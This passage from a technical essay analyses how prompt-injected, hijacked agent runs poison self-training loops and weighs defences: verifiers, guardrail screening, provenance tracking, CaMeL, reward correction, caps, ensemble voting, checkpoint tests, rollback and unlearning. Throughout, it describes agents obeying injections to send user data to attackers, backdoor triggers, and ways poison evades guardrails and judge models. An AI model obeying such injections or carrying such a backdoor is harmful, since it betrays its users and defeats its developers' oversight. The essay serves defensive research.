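The same experiments show that an ordinary verifier would help little. When GENETIC attacked the Qwen3.6 agent without extra training, 28 of the 40 reported runs carried out the attacker's task and 39 completed the user's. At most one hijacked run can have failed the user's task, so a verifier that checked only that task would have accepted at least 27 of the 28, or 96%. For GPT-OSS, the same reasoning gives at least 31 of 37, or 84%. These were short benchmark tasks that the researchers chose for being vulnerable, but the acceptance rates are far above the 60% in the running example. The Qwen3.6 agent also finished nearly all the tasks on which it resisted, so there is no sign that obeying the attacker helped it pass.

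A verifier that uses R = U × (1 − A) would reject all of these hijacked runs, and GRPO would then train the model against them. In the earlier group of eight shopping runs, the hijacked run had an advantage of 1.29, the same as the two honest successes. If the hijacked run scores zero instead, its advantage falls to −0.58 and that of the honest successes rises to 1.73. Training then discourages both the data transfer and the purchase in the hijacked run, but the honest successes still encourage the purchase.

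In *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, Yin, Li and Wang (2026) introduce FATE, a self-training loop in which a verifier scores each run on security, usefulness, avoidance of needless refusals, and whether the agent's actions are valid. FATE collects the model's failures and has the same model propose several corrected versions of each one. For tasks that software can execute, FATE resets the environment, carries out each proposal and scores it again.

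To avoid favoring agents that are safe only because they do nothing, FATE drops any proposal that falls below a minimum score for usefulness, refusals or validity, however secure it is. It then removes any proposal that scores worse than another on at least one measure and better on none. The model first trains by imitating the remaining proposals, then by reinforcement learning.

After two rounds, the attack success rate on held-out AgentDojo tasks fell from 81.2% to 54.0% for a Qwen3 model with eight billion parameters, and its task success rate under attack rose from 13.2% to 39.2%. The odds of obedience fell to a little over a quarter of what they had been. The equation for repeated rounds predicts a fall when resisting runs do better than obedient ones, but the match is loose because the model learned from corrected runs as well as from selection, and nobody was trying to poison the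 loop.

An agent that obeys more than half of injections is still a poor choice for collecting training data. After training, Yin and colleagues' models obeyed between 38.4% of injections (the largest Qwen3 model) and 71.8% (the smallest). These rates can't be compared directly with PIPETTE's because the attacks and test conditions differed.

Both methods require the developer to know what the attacker wants. In a simulation, the developer planted the injection and can write a program that checks whether the agent followed it. On a live page, the verifier has no specific behavior to check for, so A is unknown. The developer then has to fall back on general rules, such as a ban on sending data to unfamiliar addresses, or on a judge model that flags actions the user didn't request.

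Even a poor general check can change the direction of the loop. Suppose it catches a share s of hijacked runs and wrongly flags a share f of the runs that met an injection and resisted it. With a_r again the acceptance rate of resisting runs, compliance falls over repeated rounds if

(1 − s) × a_h < (1 − f) × a_r

If a_h is 60%, a_r is 50% and the check raises no false alarms, s only needs to exceed 17%. But at 17%, the check would remove only about 20 of the 120 poisoned traces in the first round. If the traces come from a teacher and the student trains on them once, the remaining 100 could be enough to create a backdoor.

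The effect of a check also depends on what it detects. A check that detects the attacker's action doesn't flag runs in which the agent resisted, but one that detects the injected text flags every run containing it, whether or not the agent obeyed. In that case s equals f, and the ratio of obedient to resisting runs doesn't change. The check still reduces the amount of injected text in the data, much as lower exposure would.

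### Screening finished traces

A developer can also run an existing guardrail model, a language model trained to spot unsafe content, over the traces before training. Boisvert and colleagues tried four such models on the data from their poisoned environments.

| Guardrail model | Poison detected, WebArena | False alarms, WebArena | Poison detected, τ-Bench | False alarms, τ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
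| AprielGuard | 69.3% | 0% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 6.6% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 50.3% |
| Granite Guardian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |

AprielGuard's result on WebArena is the only good one. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged poisoned and clean WebArena samples about equally often, so its performance was close to chance. On τ-Bench, it flagged the addresses and card numbers that customer-service work involves.

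AprielGuard seems to have detected the injected text rather than the leak. It caught only 3.2% of the WebArena samples that the researchers poisoned by hand, which contained a harmless-looking trigger instead of the injection, so a less obvious injection might also get past it. Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard detected even less when the injection was present, and the researchers suggest that it effectively disabled them. But their WebArena detection rates fell only from 0.1% and 1.0% to zero, which is too small a change to be strong evidence.

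Boisvert and colleagues argue that enough poison would remain after screening to compromise the model. For WebArena, they count 372 of 1,242 poisoned samples remaining, although a detection rate of 69.3% would leave about 381. Both numbers fall between the 225 handmade samples that first had any effect and the 454 that gave an attack success rate of 99.1%. The poisoned share of the data, about 0.7%, also falls between the levels at those two points. On τ-Bench, the effect rose from almost nothing to almost complete over 20 samples, so 372 samples on WebArena could have a very weak effect or a very strong one, and the comparison with handmade samples is only rough. They base their argument on arithmetic alone and did not run the obvious test, which is to train a student on the filtered data and measure its behaviour.

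The figures for τ-Bench support the researchers better. GPT-OSS-Safeguard would leave 158 of 200 poisoned samples, well above the 100 that gave a 97% attack success rate. By the reported rates, it would also discard half of the clean samples, which would raise the poisoned share from 5% to about 7.7%. However, the researchers counted a detection only if the model flagged the right step of the trace. A developer who discarded every trace with a flag would probably remove more than 20.8% of the poisoned samples, while still losing about half of the clean data.

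The argument also depends on the developer deleting flagged samples without reading any. AprielGuard flagged about 860 poisoned WebArena samples and raised no false alarms, so reading any one of them would have revealed the attack. The researchers describe a single injection text for that experiment, and a plain search for it would have found the rest. A real attacker could vary the wording from page to page, but each version would have to work on the agent and get past the guardrail. A detector that misses 31% of the poison can be nearly as useful as one that catches it all if the developer investigates its alarms.

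### Checking runs from other participants

A developer who accepts runs from outsiders can also check whether the model could have produced them. Blagoev and colleagues tested this in their decentralised setting, where all participants had identical models. Each participant ran the response through its own copy of the model and checked that every token was among the model's 50 most likely tokens at that point.

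This check takes little compute, and it stopped the attack that used a fixed phrase and the one that used a suspicious code library. It didn't stop the false sum, probably because a wrong digit is among the 50 most likely tokens after an equals sign. It also didn't stop the padded solutions, which the attacker had collected from the trained model. The check also fails if participants use different models, since an honest participant may then submit an unlikely response.

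The check would not catch a hijacked run in an ordinary self-training loop. The model in training wrote every token of that run, with the attacker's text in its context, so every token passes. Blagoev and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which participants share their random seeds and reproduce each response exactly, but it would also miss the hijacked run. An exact match would prove that the model wrote the response, but not that it was following its user.

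Their other defence does carry over. A judge model reads each response and decides whether it is correct and free of anything malicious, and the reward becomes

r = r_verifier × r_judge

with r_judge equal to 0 for a response that the judge calls malicious. The judge was a Qwen 2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. It completely prevented the phrase and library attacks. The false sum spread for about 50 training steps, but then the honest models unlearned it. The padded solutions got through again, because nothing in them was wrong.

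The results depended heavily on the details of the judge. Blagoev and colleagues measured how often several versions accepted malicious and good solutions, using 100 solutions from each of the two attacks. The last column shows a_h / a_c for the phrase attack, the factor by which the judge would multiply the odds of poison.

| Judge | Accepts false sums | Accepts fixed phrase | Accepts good solutions | Factor, phrase attack |
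|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, reasons first | 1.5% | 3.8% | 74.8% | 0.05 |
| 14 billion, verdict only | 19.4% | 86% | 95% | 0.91 |
| 7 billion, reasons first | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% | 0.46 |
| 32 billion, reasons first | 1.2% | 37% | 96% | 0.39 |

The 14-billion-parameter judge was nearly useless as a filter until it was asked to reason before giving its verdict. It then became a very good filter, but it also rejected a quarter of the good solutions. The largest judge was best at spotting false sums but often ignored the phrase, perhaps because it focused on the mathematics. A developer choosing the judge most accurate at the task would therefore have picked the wrong one for this attack.

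The researchers also tried letting each model judge the responses it was about to learn from. This worked poorly because a model gets the most reward by accepting every response. None of the attackers knew that a defence existed, and an attacker who did could add text aimed at the judge.

### Tracking which actions depend on outside text

The checks so far look for something suspicious in a run. Provenance tracking records where each piece of text came from and which actions depended on it, so in principle it can stop an attack even when nothing in the run looks suspicious.

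The developer's software first labels every observation by its source. The user's request and the developer's instructions are trusted, while web pages, incoming emails and downloaded files are not. Text that combines trusted and untrusted sources is untrusted. The label must also carry over to any summary the agent writes, or an injection could lose its label by passing through the agent's notes.

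The software next marks the actions that depend on untrusted text. In the shopping run, the agent clicks on a product because of what the page shows, so that click is marked. The message to the outside server is marked too, because both its address and the decision to send it came from the page. Since marking catches legitimate actions as well as the attack, the developer also needs a rule that judges marked actions by their consequences. Clicking on a product is harmless whoever suggested it, but sending the user's data to an address from an untrusted page is not. The developer trains on runs whose marked actions are all harmless and holds the others back for review.

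The hard part is working out which actions depend on outside text. A language model reads its whole context at once, so strictly speaking, every action after the first web page depends on that page. Repeating a step with the outside text removed can show whether the action changes, but many legitimate actions will change too.

Another approach is to design the agent so that its actions depend less on outside content. He et al. describe CaMeL, a system in which one model writes a plan from the user's request alone and another, with no access to tools, reads the outside content. The first model fixes the plan before the agent opens the page, so an injection can't add a tool call to it. On AgentDojo, CaMeL held the average success rate of standard attacks to 1.7% with the small Qwen3 model and 1.3% with the Llama model. Under attack, the Qwen agent finished 37.1% of its tasks with CaMeL, compared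 with 44.5% without protection. It finished fewer partly because some legitimate tasks need the agent to change its plan after reading something.

These tests used CaMeL to protect an agent while it worked, not to filter training data. Filtering is in some ways easier. A false alarm removes one run from the training data instead of spoiling a customer's task, and the software can take hours over a decision that a working agent would need in seconds. Provenance records would also make screening more useful, because when a guardrail model flagged one run, the developer could look up the page responsible and hold back every other run that opened it.

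The method fails if the attacker's text arrives through a trusted source. In the τ-Bench experiment, for example, most developers would have labelled the attacker's compliance tool as trusted.

Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, measured a similar failure in models that learn facts from a stream of true and false claims. Their system held back any claim that contradicted the original model's beliefs until a trusted source confirmed it. No lies entered by this route when attackers couldn't plant sources. When attackers planted matching sources for 30% of the lies, the system accepted those lies and ended up worse than one that relied on a judge alone. The experiment involved single facts and no agents, but it shows that a check based on trusted sources can do harm once an attacker controls some of them.

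Holding runs back loses useful training data even when the labels are right. Developers send agents to the open web, to unfamiliar codebases and to customers' inboxes because agents most need practice there. A rule that excluded every run containing untrusted text would remove most of that practice, so the agent would train mainly on safe, tidy tasks. It would also remove the runs in which the agent read an injection and ignored it.

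A narrower rule, which holds back only runs with a consequential action that depends on outside text, would keep many more runs. If it caught 5% of the 20,000 runs in the example, reviewers would have 1,000 to read. At ten minutes each, that is about 167 hours for one round of training, whereas Cursor's whole cycle takes five hours. The developer could discard all 1,000 without review, but would lose many of the runs in which the agent did something useful with what it had read. Leaving only the marked action out of the imitation loss would keep the rest of each run for training, but the model would get no practice at the consequential steps.

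## Limiting and undoing a poisoned update

Even good filters let some hijacked runs through. A developer can therefore train in a way that reduces the poison's effect, test each new version before releasing it, and keep the records needed to repair a version that turns out to be poisoned. The running example, with 120 poisoned traces among 8,040, shows roughly how much each measure would help.

### Correcting the rewards

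Cai and colleagues designed two corrections for verifiers that make mistakes at known rates. Let ρ0 be the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts and ρ1 the share of correct responses that it rejects. The backward correction replaces the verifier's reward R, which is 0 or 1, with

R̂ = (R − ρ0) / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)

In the main simulated tests, ρ0 was 0.1 and ρ1 was 0.2. An accepted response then gets a reward of 0.9/0.7, or 1.286, and a rejected one gets −0.143. A wrong response passes 10% of the time, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0. A correct response passes 80% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1. These averages are the same as a perfect verifier would give, although the verifier still makes errors on individual responses.

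The forward correction requires only ρ1. It multiplies each response's gradient by ρ1 if the verifier accepted the response and by ρ1 − 1 if it did not. In this example, those multipliers are 0.2 and −0.8. The multiplier averages zero for correct responses and −0.7 for wrong ones, so training moves the model away from wrong responses.

The corrections work well against ordinary noise. When Cai and colleagues trained a Llama model on noisy rewards, its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. With either correction, the score stayed at about 74%. With a real rule-based checker, the forward correction raised the average mathematics scores of four models by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points.

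Both corrections assume that the error rates are the same for every run, so they don't solve the problem of hijacked runs. The verifier in the running example accepts about 1% of all the runs it should reject, but 60% of the hijacked ones. A correction based on the 1% lowers the average reward for hijacked runs only from 0.6 to (0.6 − 0.01)/0.99, or 0.596, when it should be zero.

A better estimate of the average rate wouldn't help, because the backward correction gives the same reward to every accepted run. The average gain from obeying an injection instead of resisting it becomes

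(a_h − a_r) / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)

This has the same sign as a_h − a_r, so the correction can't turn a loop that encourages obedience into one that discourages it. The correction also makes the gain slightly larger, because the denominator is less than 1.

In standard GRPO, the backward correction has no effect. In the earlier group of eight shopping runs, three of which were accepted, the corrected rewards have a mean of 0.393 and a standard deviation of 0.692. Each accepted run has an advantage of (1.286 − 0.393)/0.692, or 1.29, the same as before. Cai and colleagues point out this cancellation and avoid it by not dividing by the group's standard deviation. Some of the improvement they measured may come from that change rather than from knowing the error rates.

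They also acknowledge that some bias remains when the verifier's errors depend on features of the response, and recommend making the verifier more robust in such cases. In a stress test, they varied the rate of wrongful rejections by answer format, using 5% for some formats and 45% for others. The corrected models averaged about 31% on mathematics problems, compared with 17.6% for the uncorrected model. But the false-positive rate was 20% for every format, so the test did not include what an attacker looks for, a kind of bad response that the verifier reliably accepts.

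The method for estimating ρ1 has a similar gap. A second model re-checks a random sample of the rejected responses, but the calculation treats every accepted response as correct, so accepted hijacked runs are never re-checked. Gupta and Joshi find that researchers have tested most remedies for verifier errors against only one kind of error, so success against random noise is weak evidence that a remedy protects against an attacker.

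### Capping the influence of one source

A developer can also limit how many traces any one website, account or tool contributes to a round. If all 120 poisoned traces in the example came from one shop, a cap of 10 traces per site would leave 10. But an attacker with 40 sites could supply three traces from each and lose none. With a cap of K traces per source, an attacker who controls M sources can contribute up to K × M, so how well the cap protects the developer depends on how expensive new sources are. Domain names are cheap, and user accounts are often free.

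Low caps also discard a lot of useful data. If a popular shop supplied 800 good traces, a cap of 10 would discard 790 of them. Raising the cap to 100 would let one site supply as many poisoned traces as Boisvert and colleagues needed for a working backdoor on τ-Bench. A cap works even worse for a tool that the agent calls in nearly every task, like the compromised compliance tool in their experiment.

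It may be better to cap repeated actions, because an attacker can vary the pages but the backdoor depends on many examples of the same response, such as sending data to one address. A developer could group traces by the addresses they send data to, or by the command template they use, and limit each group. Legitimate agents also repeat themselves, so the cap would have to apply only to consequential actions. The developer should also read a few traces from any group that reaches the cap.

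Another kind of cap limits how much each step can change the model. In the earlier imitation example, the push was 0.99 for the attacker's action and 0.10 for an ordinary click, so clipping every push at 0.2 would reduce the ratio between them from about ten to two. But clipping would also slow the learning of rare but useful actions, which are often what the developer most wants the model to learn.

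The dose experiments suggest that caps could help a lot in some cases and very little in others. On τ-Bench, reducing 100 poisoned samples to 80 would have cut the attack success rate from 97% to 1%, but reducing 200 to 100 would have made almost no difference.

### Training on partitions and taking a vote

Partitioning can guarantee that a limited amount of poison has no effect. The developer divides the traces into k separate parts, trains one model on each, and has all the models vote on what to do. A poisoned trace belongs to only one part, so it can change only one vote. If the winning action has n_1 votes and the runner-up has n_2, the result is certain to stay the same as long as the number of poisoned traces is less than

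(n_1 − n_2) / 2

The division by two accounts for a vote switching from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If 51 models all choose the same action, the guarantee covers 25 poisoned traces. If they split 41 to 10, it covers 15.

To cover the 120 poisoned traces in the running example this way, the developer would need at least 241 models in complete agreement. Each model would train on only about 33 traces, so it would learn very little.

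The guarantee is far more useful if all traces from the same website go in the same part, because it then covers a number of poisoned sites rather than a number of poisoned traces. With 51 parts of about 158 traces each, the vote could withstand up to 25 poisoned sites, however many traces each supplied. But an agent may open several sites in one run, and nearly all runs may use the same search engine or payment tool. An attacker who controlled such a shared service could poison every part.

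The guarantee also requires the models to learn from separate experience. In a self-training loop, 51 agents collecting their own runs on the open web could all visit the attacker's page. The developer would have to assign each agent its own sites and keep that division in every round. The base model must also be clean, since all the agents start from it.

Even then, the guarantee covers poisoning but not prompt injection. If the page still contains the attacker's instructions, many of the models may obey them even if they didn't learn to do so from poisoned data.

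For large models, the main burden is the computation needed to run them. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 51 copies need about 3.3 terabytes. Storing only a small set of added weights for each part would save most of that space, but all 51 models would still have to run for each decision. The developer could make the product cheaper to run by training a single model on the actions that the 51 agreed on, but would still have to train and run the ensemble in every round.

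Voting also works better for labels than for agents' actions, because two image classifiers can both answer "dog", while two agents may write different messages that do the same thing. The developer would have to compare the tool each agent calls and the important arguments of that call, such as the recipient of a message, and ignore differences in wording.

### Testing each checkpoint before release

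Before releasing a new checkpoint, a developer can run it on tasks with planted injections, have a program check which injections it obeys, and compare how often it obeys them with the previous version's rate. This test would easily have caught the change in Boisvert and colleagues' τ-Bench student, which came to obey the injection in every task. Cursor tests for serious regressions before release, but a poisoned model that does its ordinary work well might not show any.

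Smaller changes take many more tests to detect. Suppose compliance rises from 17% to 24% in one round, as in the first column of the earlier table. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need to run each version on about 520 tasks. If each round multiplies the odds of compliance by only 1.05, compliance rises from 17% to 17.7% in one round, and detecting that would take about 46,000 tasks per version.

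But a developer who compares the new checkpoint with one from ten rounds earlier needs far fewer tests. Over ten rounds, the same slow growth raises compliance from 17% to 25%, and about 400 tasks per version would be enough to detect that difference. Lin and colleagues recommend this kind of long-term monitoring because small losses can each pass a check on a single generation and still add up. Their argument is persuasive here, and the remedy takes little extra work. The developer should keep a fixed reference checkpoint and compare every new version with both it and the last release.

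The planted injections should cover many kinds of attack, and some should be new in each round. Otherwise, a model trained to resist injections may do well on the familiar ones and badly on others. The test can also miss poison that makes the model more likely to obey one particular text but not injections in general.

A trigger that contains no instruction, like the harmless-looking passage in Boisvert and colleagues' handmade traces, is even harder to detect. Tests with planted instructions would not contain it, so a poisoned model could pass all of them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend automated tests at every checkpoint, including intermediate ones, but think behavioural tests alone are unlikely to find even basic backdoors. They want developers to examine the model's weights and internal activity too. The backdoor scanners described earlier might be suitable for this.

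A self-training developer has one advantage in looking for unknown triggers, which is that the trigger must be somewhere in the training traces. The developer can show both checkpoints the pages and tool results from the latest round, and look for consequential actions that have become much more likely:

log π_new(a | h) − log π_old(a | h)

Here h is the history in a trace and a is the action that followed it. If the probability of a data transfer rises from 1% to 99%, the difference is 4.6, and someone should read that trace. This check would work best on traces from another model or a contributor, because the attacker's action may be new to the model being trained. A model that imitates its own runs may already take the action half the time, so the increase would be much smaller. It's also unclear how many useful new skills would score as high as a backdoor.

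### Records and rollback

To undo a poisoned update, the developer has to know which traces went into which checkpoint. Banerjee and Aarne propose keeping a snapshot of every training step that includes the weights before and after, the gradients, the random seeds, the batch of data and other settings. They admit this would probably create serious storage problems. They also want a record of which model produced each model-generated sample. Signed records of each checkpoint would let the developer confirm that a restored file is the right one.

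A self-training loop can work with less. The most useful record for each trace would contain the checkpoint that produced it, the sites and tools it used, the verifier's verdict, and the round in which the developer trained on it. If the average trace is 200 kilobytes, the 8,040 traces in the example need only about 1.6 gigabytes. Saving the weights every five hours would take about 112 terabytes a year for a 32-billion-parameter model and about 3.5 petabytes for a trillion-parameter model, so the developer might keep every recent checkpoint and only some of the older ones. Keeping traces from customers' sessions is also difficult if the developer has promised to delete them.

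These are recommendations and estimates, not established practice. Banerjee and Aarne describe all their proposed approaches as significantly underdeveloped and call on NIST to write voluntary frameworks with concrete technical guidance. They also recommend that more than one person approve each model before release. That would be a considerable burden for a developer releasing several versions a day.

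Developers can restore a saved checkpoint, which limits the claim by Lin and colleagues that changes to weights can't be precisely rolled back. In the evolutionary cycle they describe, an agent typically updates itself in place instead of creating a separate copy, and a system that overwrites its only copy of the weights does lose the old version. But training doesn't prevent developers from saving the old weights first. Lin and colleagues also criticise the two assistants in their case studies for lacking version-controlled rollback, which suggests that they consider rollback useful.

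Their claim is much stronger for an update in the middle of a sequence. After T rounds, the weights are

W_T = W_0 + ΔW_1 + ΔW_2 + … + ΔW_T

Subtracting ΔW_5 would not produce the model the developer would have had without round 5. Each later update started from the weights left by round 5, and the later runs came from models that round 5 had altered. Text files can have the same problem, as with the surviving copies in Wu and colleagues' program libraries.

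If the poison entered 100 rounds ago and each round takes five hours, undoing it by returning to an earlier checkpoint discards about three weeks of improvement. The developer can find the first affected checkpoint by testing the middle one and repeatedly halving the range, which takes about seven tests if the trigger is known and the behaviour has persisted since it first appeared.

Even the checkpoint just before the first affected one may be too late. Suppose a loop takes in 10 poisoned traces per round and the τ-Bench thresholds apply to the running total. After eight rounds, the model would still pass almost every test with the trigger present, but two more rounds would complete the backdoor. A developer who restored the eighth-round checkpoint would get a model already trained on 80 poisoned traces. It would be safer to find the earliest stored trace that contains the attacker's action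 and restore a checkpoint from before the model trained on it.

### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

If the developer knows the address that received the stolen data, an ordinary text search may find the poisoned traces. Data attribution is for harder cases, where the actions or wording vary. It estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. One simple measure uses the same gradients as the earlier formula for clean training:

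Influence of trace z = Σ η_t × (g_b,t · g_z,t), summed over the updates that used z

Here g_b,t is the gradient of the loss on an example of the bad behaviour, g_z,t is the gradient of the loss on trace z, and η_t is the size of the update. A large positive value means training on z made the behaviour more likely. The calculation needs saved checkpoints and at least one example of the behaviour. For each checkpoint used, it takes roughly as much computing as another pass through the training data.

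The attribution measure ignores indirect effects, which matter when a model trains on its own runs. For example, a poisoned trace from round 3 may have caused the model to produce a hijacked run in round 7. Attribution could rank the round 7 trace higher even though the round 3 trace was the origin, so the developer needs the record of which checkpoint produced each run to find the original trace.

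Evidence that attribution works against backdoors is limited. Banerjee and Aarne list as an open problem whether a developer who knows the bad behaviour can reliably find the samples that caused it, though they expect this to be easier than filtering for unknown poison. They also cite *Phantom Transfer*, an attack by Draganov and colleagues whose poisoned datasets evade defenders who know the attack's exact goal. Hijacked runs should be easier to find than the samples in those datasets, because each run's trace openly shows the harmful action.

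### Unlearning and retraining

Once the developer has found the poisoned traces, the fastest repair is to train the current model against them. The developer can keep each page or tool result but replace the attacker's action with the correct one. These corrected traces contain the trigger, unlike ordinary clean data, so they increase m in the earlier formula π† = n/(n + m). If the new training set has 120 corrected traces and no poisoned ones, the loss is smallest when the model never takes the attacker's action.

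In Blagoev and colleagues' experiment, the honest models unlearned the false sum under a judge that penalised it, which is some direct evidence that continued training can remove bad behaviour. But this case was fairly easy, because the behaviour appeared openly and training kept producing examples to penalise. If a backdoor has a rare trigger, the developer has no such examples until someone finds the trigger.

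Corrected examples may also teach the model to resist only the exact text they contain, so the developer should test the repaired model on variations of the trigger that were not in the repair data. Later training could undo the repair as well. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that safety training depends on a small part of the space of possible weight changes, which further training easily disrupts. The developer should therefore keep the repair examples in the training data and test every later release with the trigger.

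Retraining without the suspect traces is slower but leaves less doubt that the poison is gone. The developer restores a checkpoint from before the infection, removes the poisoned traces and repeats the later rounds. The result won't exactly match the model that would have existed without the attack. Banerjee and Aarne note that training is not deterministic, and a restored agent would also produce different runs from then on.

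Reusing the later traces saves developers from collecting new ones, but many of the reused traces came from infected models. Banerjee and Aarne warn of subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that seems unrelated to it. This happens only when the two models derive from the same base model, as successive checkpoints in a self-training loop always do. It is less clear whether a backdoor with a rare trigger can spread this way, but a cautious developer would collect new runs for the most important tasks.

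The developer doesn't have to find every poisoned trace for retraining to work. If a search finds 90% of the 120 poisoned traces, the 12 that remain are far fewer than the 80 at which the τ-Bench attack first had any effect. Removing every trace that opened the attacker's page would catch more of them, but would also discard the useful runs in which the agent read the injection and ignored it. In the earlier version of the example, where 140 such runs passed the verifier, this would remove 260 traces, or about 3% of the data.

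A developer who split the traces into parts and trained a separate model on each would have less to redo. If all the suspect traces came from one site and went into one part, only that part's model would need retraining, on about 158 traces instead of 8,040. In an ordinary loop, the developer has to repeat every round since the infection, and should first block the attacker's page so that the restored model doesn't learn from it again.
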